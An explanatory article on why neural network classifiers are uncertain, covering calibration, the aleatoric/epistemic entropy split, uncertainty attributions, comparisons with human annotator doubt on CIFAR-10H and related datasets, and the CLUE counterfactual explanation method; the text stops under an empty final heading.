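# Why neural networks are uncertain, and whether their reasons match the evidence people use

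## What an uncertainty estimate is and what it means to explain one

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. It usually also returns a number for how uncertain its answer is. Hospitals and banks can use that number to decide which cases a machine may settle and which should go to a person, but they cannot tell from the number alone why the network is uncertain. A network may be uncertain about a chest X-ray because the image is blurred, because the disease was rare in its training data, or because of a printed label in the corner that no radiologist would look at. The remedy is a new scan if the image is blurred, more training data if the disease was rare, and a repair to the model if the label caused the uncertainty.

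An uncertainty explanation is any account of what made a model unsure, whether in terms of input features, image regions, concepts, words or training examples. There are many methods for estimating uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) sort the main ones into five families in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but they describe the explanation of uncertainty as under-explored.

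### How a classifier arrives at a probability

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "wolf" and "fox" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These numbers are positive and sum to one, so they obey the rules of probability, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that softmax does not guarantee that they are well calibrated.

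A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a program that reads retina scans. If the program is calibrated, 80% of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease should show disease. They offer two reasons why softmax outputs tend to be poorly calibrated. First, training rewards a network mainly for accurate answers. It penalises confident errors on the training data to some extent, but that gives no particular reason to believe that outputs of 99.9% are right more often than outputs of 95%. Second, the network cannot answer "none of the above". If a bug is squashed across a handwritten zip code, the program that reads the code must still assign the ten digits probabilities that add up to one.

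In practice, networks have mostly erred toward overconfidence. Guo and colleagues established in 2017 that the accurate networks of the time were systematically overconfident, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. With a temperature of 2, the probability of "dog" in the example above falls from 0.67 to 0.51, and "dog" stays in first place. Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers, a newer design of image network, were better calibrated from the start than the older convolutional networks, so they seem to need less of this correction.

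This kind of repair works only on data similar to the data used to make it. If the data a model is used on differs from its training data, which is called domain shift, a calibrated network can again be confidently wrong. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that then has to drive in snow in Boston.

### Entropy and its two parts

Predictive uncertainty is a number that expresses how unsure a model is of one particular output. The crudest version is one minus the top probability. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution and measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

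H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that puts everything on one class has an entropy of 0 bits, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has about 0.47, and an even split between two classes has 1, the most that two classes allow. Ten classes allow about 3.3.

Entropy can be high for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 remains ambiguous however many digits the network has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more suitable data could reduce it. A single run of an ordinary network produces one distribution, and the two kinds of uncertainty can't be distinguished from its entropy alone. To separate them, researchers usually obtain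 several distributions for the same input and check whether they agree.

A deep ensemble, proposed by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, consists of several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and may diverge on others. Ensembles commonly have five members, which takes five times the computation of a single network. Monte Carlo dropout gets multiple predictions from one network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that if dropout is left on after training and the same input is run many times, the spread of the outputs can serve as an estimate of uncertainty. This needs no extra training. But the versions of the network that dropout produces resemble each other closely, and Gillis and Trappenberg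 report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies and found that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were the most frequently used methods. Both give low uncertainty when every member has learned the same mistake, because the members all agree.

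Given N members with predictions p₁ to p_N, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits as follows:

H(average of the pᵢ) = average of the H(pᵢ) + remainder.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual members is the aleatoric part. The remainder is the epistemic part, which is zero when all members give the same distribution. Information theorists call it mutual information, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

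Suppose one ensemble member gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53. If both members instead give (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. A user who sees only the total cannot tell whether two fairly sure networks disagree or two unsure ones agree.

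| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |

The lower half of the table shows why one should not take the names of the parts too literally. Members that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different answers, yet the formula classifies 97% of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Wimmer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the epistemic part stays small when predictions are diffuse but distinct, even though the members disagree.

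*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two classes and a given total uncertainty, the aleatoric part is smallest when all ensemble members but at most one are completely certain. The pair (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) meets this condition, so no two members could produce its total of 0.286 bits with less than 0.234 bits of it aleatoric. At least 82% of the uncertainty therefore has to count as ambiguity in the data, whether or not the data are ambiguous. The constraint applies only where the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits for an ensemble of N members, which is half a bit for two members and a fifth of a bit for five, so it affects larger ensembles less. It affects larger networks more, because they make more of the very confident predictions that fall in this range. When Christensen and colleagues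 went from networks of 4 million parameters to networks of 41 million, the epistemic share of the total shrank to roughly 20%, although they do not claim that the constraint is the only cause.

Measurements on trained networks also suggest that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to separate. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also cites a finding that epistemic estimates predicted noise among human annotators as well as aleatoric estimates did, which should not happen if each estimate tracked its own cause. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the entropy split and one rival method, and neither separated the two kinds. *Structural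 Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from training one part of a network on prediction error and a separate part on persistent ambiguity in the labels. Across five benchmarks, the correlation between the two estimates dropped substantially, and the aleatoric estimates followed the ambiguity in the annotations.

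Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the use of reducibility to separate the two, and cites an earlier observation by Baan and colleagues that the source of uncertainty is independent of whether anyone can reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features available. Calling an ensemble's uncertainty "mostly epistemic" therefore describes how its outputs relate to one another, but doesn't identify what in the input made them relate that way.

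### Explaining the doubt and not the answer

Most explanation methods for neural networks explain the prediction rather than its uncertainty. A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a table column, a share of the credit for the output. If a network classifies a photograph as "dog" with a probability of 0.6, the attribution might highlight the muzzle as evidence for "dog". This does not explain the remaining 0.4, which may come from grey fur and snow that the network associates with wolves, or from a shadow across the ears.

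An uncertainty attribution gives each input feature a share of the uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) formally defines it as a mapping from an instance with J features to J numbers, each the amount of uncertainty that one feature contributed. Bley and colleagues compute it from an ensemble by making an ordinary feature attribution for each member, then taking the variance of each feature's attribution across the members. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues adopt the same procedure in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026).

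In an invented example, two ensemble members give "dog" scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The muzzle contributes 0.6 in both, while the ears contribute +0.3 in one and −0.3 in the other. On average the muzzle contributes 0.6 and the ears nothing, so the muzzle alone explains the prediction. The ears' contributions have a variance of 0.09, equal to the variance of the two scores, and the muzzle's have none, so the ears alone explain the uncertainty. In real networks, the contributions of different features vary together, and a feature-by-feature variance omits this covariation. The procedure also requires attributions that add up to the output and scale with it, which some popular methods don't provide.

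A single feature can drive both a prediction and its uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues describe a model that predicts house prices and relies heavily on size. For a house far larger than any in the training data, size drives the predicted price and also makes that price uncertain. This example is a counterexample to the assumption Brown and Talbert used to judge uncertainty attributions, that uncertain features count against the prediction.

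An attribution also depends on the quantity it divides up. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The shares may describe a model's errors, the width of its prediction interval or the variance of its predictions when the input changes slightly. Two uncertainty attributions of the same image can therefore highlight different pixels without either being wrong.

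### Faithfulness, human match and transfer

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what drives the model's uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues call it correctness, and they warn that unfaithful attributions can lead to poor decisions about which data to collect or which cases a person should review. The natural test is to alter the identified feature and see whether the uncertainty falls. Researchers can run a stricter test when they have planted the true cause of the uncertainty themselves. A good average score may hide uneven quality. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites work by Dai and colleagues that found explanations of neural networks' predictions are often more faithful for some groups of people than for others.

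Human match is how closely the causes an explanation names agree with what people cite when they are unsure about the same input or task. It is similar to what Schiller and colleagues call coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with domain knowledge or beliefs, but human match requires a record of people's actual doubts.

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For the X-ray with the printed label, an explanation that points to the label may be perfectly faithful but match nothing a radiologist would say. One that points to a faint shadow on the lung may satisfy every radiologist even though the model relied only on the label. This is the worse failure, because nobody then has a reason to look further. When a faithful explanation matches poorly, the mismatch is a finding about the model. The explainability gap is the part of a model's uncertainty that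 cannot be explained by anything a human observer would recognise as evidence.

A poor match is not always a flaw in the model, however. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* notes that users of a decision support system often have access to more features than the model does. For example, a doctor who knows the patient's history may have no doubt about how to read a scan that is ambiguous on its own.

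An explanation of a network's uncertainty transfers if it is fitted on one dataset and also predicts uncertainty on another. Suppose small lesions account for most of a network's uncertainty at one hospital, and doctors there also hesitate over small lesions. At a second hospital with a different scanner, image noise might be the main cause instead, so the explanation would hold only at the first hospital.

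### What counts as a record of human doubt

Disagreement between annotators is the easiest record of human uncertainty to collect. CIFAR-10H contains the labels that many people gave to the same small photographs. If half of them choose "cat" and half choose "dog", the entropy of their votes is 1 bit, which we can compare directly with the entropy of a network's prediction. But the votes have the same weakness as an ensemble's total uncertainty. An even split may mean either that two groups were quite sure of different answers or that everyone was guessing.

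Asking annotators to state their confidence removes that ambiguity. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* describes a companion collection, CIFAR-10S, in which every annotator supplied a soft label, spreading belief over several classes instead of voting for one. Its creators showed that networks trained on these individual soft labels are better calibrated than networks trained on pooled votes. With such data, the formula that splits a network's uncertainty could in principle also split human uncertainty into the doubt within each person and the disagreement between people.

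Both records measure only how much people doubt, so a network whose entropy rises and falls with people's doubt might still be reacting to something else in the pictures. Human-annotated uncertainty maps, which Patro and colleagues compared with their attributions, are a better check because they mark where in an image the doubt lies. Only the reasons people give, such as a lesion that is too small or a border that is too faint, can be compared with an uncertainty explanation cause by cause, as researchers have done with the reasons of doctors who look for multiple sclerosis in brain scans. Collecting reasons takes up experts' time, and the reasons may themselves be unfaithful, because a person's account of why a case was hard may leave out what made it hard.

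## Everyday images: do networks and people doubt the same pictures?

Photographs of everyday things are convenient for comparing a network's uncertainty with people's, because anyone can label them. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) made this comparison on three public image collections in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*. They found weak correlations, at most 0.35 on one collection and practically zero on another, although they had expected a strong one. How much these numbers mean depends partly on how each collection recorded human doubt.

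### Votes as a record of doubt

The oldest of the three collections is CIFAR-10H. It builds on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers showed the 10,000 test images to 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker clicked one of the ten labels for each of 200 images. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these. That left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

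The CIFAR-10H researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are so poor in quality. People rarely mislabel a sharp photograph of an object that fits only one class, so a few dozen votes on one would reveal little. Even in CIFAR-10H, most of the disagreement is on about 30% of the images.

CIFAR-N covers the 50,000 training images instead. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three workers label each ten-class image. They paid workers three cents per ten images, plus a bonus for those who did many. All three workers agreed on 60% of the images. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, compared with about 5% in CIFAR-10H. Both sets of pictures come from the same source, so the extra errors probably come more from how people did the task than from what the pictures show.

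Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues collected the third set, ImageNet-16H, for *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). It has 4,800 images in 16 classes, with visual noise added at four strengths. People chose a label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

### Whether a divided crowd means doubtful people

A unanimous vote can come from people who are all unsure, just as a split vote can come from people who are each sure of their answer. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of a picture that every annotator considers 51% likely to show one class and 49% likely to show another. They all vote for the first class, so the entropy of the votes is 0 bits, even though each annotator's uncertainty is almost exactly 1 bit.

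For CIFAR-10S, Collins and colleagues asked 248 people to give an image's most probable label and its probability, optionally a second label and its probability, and any labels that were definitely wrong. If the probabilities added up to less than 100%, the researchers spread the remainder over the labels that the person had not ruled out. The dataset covers 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which had divided the CIFAR-10H annotators, and about six people labeled each image.

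The entropy of these averaged labels has a correlation of 0.596 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes, so the votes are a fair but imprecise guide to what people report when they can express doubt. The correlation does not isolate each person's own doubt, because an average over six people also includes the disagreement between them.

Each annotator also saw two images twice. Only about 7% of people changed the label they rated most probable the second time, and those who kept it changed its probability by 6% on average. If annotators disagreed mainly because they were guessing, we would expect more of them to change their answers. But the repeats came within a single batch of 27 images, so people may have remembered their first answers.

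Stated probabilities also reflect people's doubt only indirectly. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people take the uncertainty of their senses into account when they report confidence, but that simple rules of thumb described the reports better than the theory that confidence equals the probability of being right. Most older models of confidence deal with two-way choices between simple stimuli. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, write that nobody yet understands well how people form confidence about natural images with many possible answers. Collins and colleagues also caution that two annotators may mean different things by "50%".

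Disagreement among many people is therefore better evidence of how ambiguous a picture is for a population than of whether any one person doubts it. This matters when a system passes uncertain cases to a single reviewer, who may be sure about a picture that other people disagree about.

### How the networks compare

Mendes and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation across images between the networks' predictive entropy and the entropy of people's votes. This correlation is 1 if the two quantities increase together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. On the two CIFAR collections, they trained ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. For ImageNet-16H, they fine-tuned the larger ResNet50 on the original images and tested it on the noisy ones. They do not say whether their measure of human uncertainty included the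 ImageNet-16H confidence ratings.

They estimated the networks' uncertainty in six ways. The baseline was ordinary training with Monte Carlo dropout. EUAT, an earlier method of their own, trains a network to be uncertain when it is wrong and certain when it is right. CALS puts more weight on hard examples during training, class by class. Isotonic regression adjusts the confidence scores after training, and DEUP is designed to predict epistemic uncertainty directly. The sixth method was a deep ensemble. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in which the networks learned from people's votes.

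| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with dropout | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| EUAT | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| CALS | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| DEUP | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary training on human votes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Apart from DEUP, the choice of method makes little difference. DEUP's figures may be low because it is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. Mendes and colleagues assume that people's doubt about familiar objects is mostly aleatoric, and if they are right, DEUP should match it poorly.

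A correlation of 0.35 means that a straight-line relation accounts for about 12% of the variation. In tests by Mendes and colleagues, human and network uncertainty have weak but statistically significant correlations on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. Only CIFAR-N shows no detectable relation. Their conclusion that human and network uncertainty have no significant correlation therefore overstates their result.

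CIFAR-N is also the crudest record of human doubt. Mendes and colleagues say it has four to six judgments per image, but Wei and colleagues collected three. With three votes, the entropy can take only three values: 0 bits if everyone agrees, 0.92 if two agree and 1.58 if nobody does. If each person has an 80% chance of calling a picture a cat and a 20% chance of calling it a dog, three people will agree 52% of the time, and the picture will then count as free of doubt. Coarse and careless labels should weaken any correlation, but it is hard to see how they alone could reduce it from 0.22 to 0.003, and Mendes and colleagues do not explain the drop.

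They also sorted the images by difficulty. An image was easy if people and the network both got it right, medium if only people did, and difficult if people got it wrong. They saw no clear pattern, but on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, all six methods had their lowest correlation on the medium images, never above 0.10. These are the images on which a person could correct the network. The correlation may be low because people had few doubts about these images, leaving little for the network's uncertainty to match.

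Judging these correlations properly requires knowing how well one group of people would predict another group's doubts. Steyvers and colleagues estimated something close to this for ImageNet-16H. They fitted a statistical model in which each person or network has hidden scores for the possible labels, and estimated how strongly the scores of any two observers correlate. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and about 0.4 for a person and a network. These results suggest that networks share some of people's doubts, but fewer than people share with each other. They cannot be compared directly with the correlations in the table, which are between entropies.

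People and networks sometimes struggle with different pictures. Steyvers and colleagues show noisy images of bears and ovens that at least four of five networks classified correctly, although all six people gave low-confidence answers and at most one was right. The paper also shows cars and cats that all six people identified with high confidence but at most one network recognised.

### Training on the votes

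Pooled votes can also serve as soft labels for training. If 30 of 50 people choose "cat" and 20 choose "dog", the network's training target is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", instead of the 1 and 0 of an ordinary label. When Mendes and colleagues trained networks on soft labels, the correlations with human uncertainty rose to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. The correlation on CIFAR-N reached 0.09, which was still not significant. They also write in their abstract that soft labels can improve calibration without harming accuracy, but they report neither calibration error nor accuracy for these networks, so the evidence for that claim has to come from the earlier studies.

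Peterson and colleagues found that convolutional networks were slightly more accurate when trained on the CIFAR-10H votes instead of ordinary labels. Across eight network designs, average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a test set less like the training images, where for example a zebra counted as a horse, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on votes were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

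This could be an effect of soft targets in general. Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on class averages, so that every photograph of a dog had the same target, based on the votes for all the dogs. These networks matched people's votes better than networks trained on ordinary labels, but networks trained on the votes for each image matched them better still. The networks trained on votes for each image had evidently learned something about which pictures divide people, as well as which classes do.

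Improving calibration seems to require less information from people. Collins and colleagues changed the labels of 900 images in a training set of about 7,000 and measured calibration error against held-out CIFAR-10H votes. The error was 0.277 with ordinary labels, 0.201 with CIFAR-10H votes and 0.203 with CIFAR-10S labels. Uniform labels, which carry no information about the picture, also gave 0.203. Human labels did better than uniform labels on cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a network gives less probability to the answers people chose.

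In a second test, the researchers drew a single annotator's label at each training step instead of using the average. CIFAR-10S then had a slightly lower error than CIFAR-10H (0.184 against 0.194). Label smoothing had a lower error still, 0.175, although it moves a little probability from the correct class to all classes equally and so treats a deer as no more similar to a dog than to a ship. A network can therefore become better calibrated without learning anything about why people hesitate.

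CIFAR-10S is also slow to collect. An annotator needed about 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote, so six soft labels took roughly twice as long as 51 votes. Collins and colleagues recount that by 2022 researchers had also used the CIFAR-10H votes to test the reliability of large pretrained models and to study how people and machines work together.

### The same doubt for different reasons

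A network and a group of people can be equally uncertain about a picture for different reasons. For example, half the people who see a slightly blurred CIFAR-10 picture of a deer in a fenced field might vote "deer" and half "horse", because the blur hides the head. A network might also give each of these classes a probability of 0.5, so that both entropies are 1 bit, because the animal's outline favours "deer" but nearly all the animals in fenced fields in its training data were horses. Sharpening the picture would lead the people to agree on "deer" but leave the network at 0.5. Moving the blurred animal into a forest would remove the network's uncertainty but leave the people divided.

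People and a network can also be uncertain for the same reason but to different degrees. Suppose blur is the only cause of uncertainty for both, but 90% of people vote "deer" while the network gives "deer" a probability of 0.6. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.97 bits, so comparing the amounts of uncertainty would show a mismatch, even though sharpening the picture would remove the uncertainty in both cases.

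Averaging over thousands of pictures does not solve this problem if the causes occur together. Animals photographed from far away tend to be blurrier and to have more background around them. If people respond to the blur and a network responds to the background, their uncertainty may correlate well across the whole collection but not on sharp photographs of distant animals. Training on votes could produce such a network, because votes record how people answered and not what made them hesitate.

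Weak correlations are just as open to interpretation. Mendes and colleagues take theirs as a sign that people and networks rely on fundamentally different mechanisms. That may be true, but the correlations would also be weak if both responded to blur and background but weighted them differently, or if three votes are a poor measure of human doubt.

The full distribution of answers is somewhat more informative than its entropy. A network that splits its answers between "cat" and "ship" can have the same entropy as people who split theirs between "cat" and "dog", but almost certainly not for the same reason. Peterson and colleagues found images for which their best conventionally trained network and people agreed on the top answer but differed systematically over the alternatives. Where the alternatives match too, as with the deer, researchers need other evidence to compare the reasons, such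 as marks on the ambiguous regions of an image or doctors' explanations of why they hesitated over a scan.

Researchers can also use the amount of uncertainty to identify a reason for it if they change one possible cause and keep everything else the same. The noise in ImageNet-16H comes close to such a test. Mendes and colleagues report that both people and networks were more uncertain about noisy images, so noise is probably a shared reason for doubt, even though their uncertainty about individual pictures often differs.

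## Digits and loan records: changing an input until the model becomes sure

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that starts with an input a network is unsure about and searches for a small change that would make the network sure. If straightening one stroke of a handwritten digit removes the uncertainty, that stroke is the explanation. Researchers therefore don't have to suspect a cause in advance, as they do when they add noise to photographs to see whether a network becomes less sure. The method, called counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), works on pictures and on tables such as loan records. It is unrelated to a fact-checking method of the same name. "Counterfactual" refers only to the altered input. If a network becomes sure about a loan record when a higher income is entered, we learn how the network responds to income, but not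 whether a raise would make the applicant repay.

### How the search works

CLUE uses two models. One is the network whose uncertainty we want to explain. Antorán and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks, which keep many plausible settings of their weights and average the predictions, much as a very large ensemble would. The other is a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to compress inputs and rebuild them. Its encoder turns a 784-pixel digit into a latent code of 20 numbers, and its decoder turns a code back into a picture. Because the decoder has only learned to draw digits, a small change to the code tends to alter the slant of a stroke or the size of a loop instead of a few scattered pixels.

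For an original input x₀, CLUE looks for the latent code z that minimises

L(z) = H(g(z)) + d(g(z), x₀),

where g(z) is the input that the decoder produces from z. The term H is the network's uncertainty about that input: predictive entropy if the network chooses a class, or a standard deviation if it predicts a quantity. The term d is the distance from the original, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two inputs, multiplied by a weight. Antorán and colleagues chose the weight for each dataset so that the two terms were of similar size. They could also add a penalty for changing the network's prediction, but they set it to zero in their main experiments.

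The search runs as follows:

1. Encode the original input to get a starting code.
2. Decode the code, ask the network how unsure it is about the result, and add the distance from the original.
3. Calculate how the total would change if each number in the code changed slightly, and move the code in the direction that lowers the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling, for at most 35 rounds.
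5. Decode the final code and compare the result with the original.

Suppose a digit could be a 7 or a 9 because a hook at the top almost meets the stem. In this invented example, leaving the digit nearly unchanged gives an entropy of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, totaling 1.0. Closing the hook into a loop gives 0.1 and 0.3, totaling 0.4. Replacing the digit with a textbook 7 gives 0.01 and 0.9, totaling 0.91. The search should settle on the closed loop because it has the lowest total, and the few pixels that close it are the explanation.

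For tables, CLUE shows every change to a category but hides changes to a number of less than 15 percentile points, since these may only be autoencoder errors. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2019), an earlier thesis on the method, applies it to a Boston district where a network predicted a house price of $15,050 with a standard deviation of $3,740. CLUE raised the pupil-teacher ratio from 15 to 19 and lowered the share of poorer residents from 34% to 16%. The standard deviation fell to $2,290, while the predicted price rose only to $16,200. The explanation is therefore that it is unusual for a district to have both few pupils per teacher and many poor residents. Antorán Cabiscol suggests that someone who knows that poorer families tend to be larger might add birth rates to the data. The person has to supply that idea, because CLUE identifies columns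 but does not give reasons.

### What goes wrong with raw pixels

Antorán and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adjusting the pixels directly without the autoencoder. They moved all the pixels of an uncertain digit one step in the direction that lowered the entropy fastest. The entropy fell, but noise covered the digit, including in places where every digit in the collection is blank. This is an adversarial example, an input with changes that exploit a weakness of the network and mean nothing to a person. If we did the same to the digit with the hook, the network might become sure of a 9 while people still hesitated between 7 and 9. An engineer could learn from this that the network is fragile, but not which stroke had made it unsure.

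The same problem occurs with tables, where an unrestricted search might change a loan applicant's age to −10 to make the network sure about her. CLUE avoids such answers because it only searches inputs that its decoder can produce, and the decoder has learned what digits or loan records usually look like.

### Tests on artificial data

A network can become sure of nonsense, so a drop in its uncertainty is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Antorán and colleagues therefore created data whose true ambiguity they could calculate. They trained another generative model on a real dataset, treated that model as the truth, and drew artificial examples from it. They then trained the network and the autoencoder on these examples and used the "true" model to check whether CLUE's altered inputs were less ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network, not the data, so they measured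 its reduction indirectly, by how much the network's error fell.

They used five datasets: LSAT (law students' academic performance), COMPAS (whether criminal defendants reoffend), Wine (ratings of red wine), Credit (whether credit card clients default) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They compared CLUE with two alternatives. Local sensitivity is the single step in raw inputs described above. U-FIDO, which they adapted from a method for explaining predictions, selects some features and replaces them with values a generative model predicts from the remaining features. The scores in the table combine how much uncertainty a method removes with how little it changes the input. They range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and each cell lists the epistemic score first and the aleatoric score second.

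| Dataset | Local sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.31 |
| Wine | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.02 |
| Credit | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| MNIST | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.50 |

CLUE and U-FIDO each had the best score in four of the ten comparisons. CLUE had a clear lead only on the digits, which have by far the most features. It did better when the score favored altered inputs that were realistic instead of ones that were close to the original. Antorán and colleagues write that it then performed best in eight of ten comparisons, but in their numbers it won six and tied one.

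On the real MNIST data, CLUE and local sensitivity lowered the entropy by similar amounts (0.63 and 0.60), but local sensitivity produced pictures much less like any training digit. On the real COMPAS data, CLUE lowered the entropy by only 0.014 on average, although a record needed an entropy of at least 0.2 to count as uncertain. CLUE therefore explained very little for many of these defendants.

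### Can people predict when the network will be unsure?

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They showed machine learning graduate students two records from LSAT or COMPAS, one that the network was unsure about and one that it was sure about, and asked whether the network would be sure about a third. Four groups of ten each answered 18 questions. Only the source of the sure record differed between groups. One group saw CLUE's altered version of the unsure record, and another saw the version from local sensitivity. A third saw a real record that another person had picked as similar to the unsure one ("Human CLUE"), and the last saw a real record picked at random.

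| Source of the sure record | All questions | Network sure | Network unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Human CLUE | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 53% | 21% | 93% |

CLUE's lead is large and its p-values are tiny, although the significance test requires independent answers, and Antorán and colleagues concede that these may not be. Almost all of the lead comes from records the network was sure about. Participants in a pilot study had matched the third record in each question with a similar record that the network was unsure about, so "unsure" was the natural guess. The percentages imply that the answer was "sure" for ten questions and "unsure" for eight, and that the group shown random records answered "unsure" about five times out of six. CLUE mainly helped people see when a record lacked whatever had made the network unsure.

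In a smaller study, researchers planted a cause of uncertainty by removing some digits from a network's training set. They kept only fours, sevens and nines, then removed 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or closely resembled those that did. They also removed fours with closed, triangular tops. A network trained on the remaining digits was unsure about dashed sevens and closed fours. Five graduate students saw examples of digits the network was sure and unsure about, then predicted its uncertainty on new digits with 67% accuracy. Five others also saw how CLUE would change the digits the network was unsure about, and their accuracy was 88%.

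Success in these studies shows that people can predict when the network will be unsure, but they may not share its reasons. For example, many people write a dash through their sevens and read such sevens easily. They could learn from CLUE that the dash makes the network unsure, and predict its uncertainty correctly, while still considering the dash irrelevant to whether the digit is a seven. The explanation would then be faithful and useful, but a poor match for the evidence people use.

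The Human CLUE group comes closer to a test of shared reasons. If people had judged records comparable by what mattered to the network, their choices should have helped much more than random ones. On the records the network was sure about, they raised accuracy only from 31% to 38%. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the people choosing could only pick real records, while CLUE could invent one, and nobody asked them which features made a record hard to judge.

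### Many changes, one uncertainty

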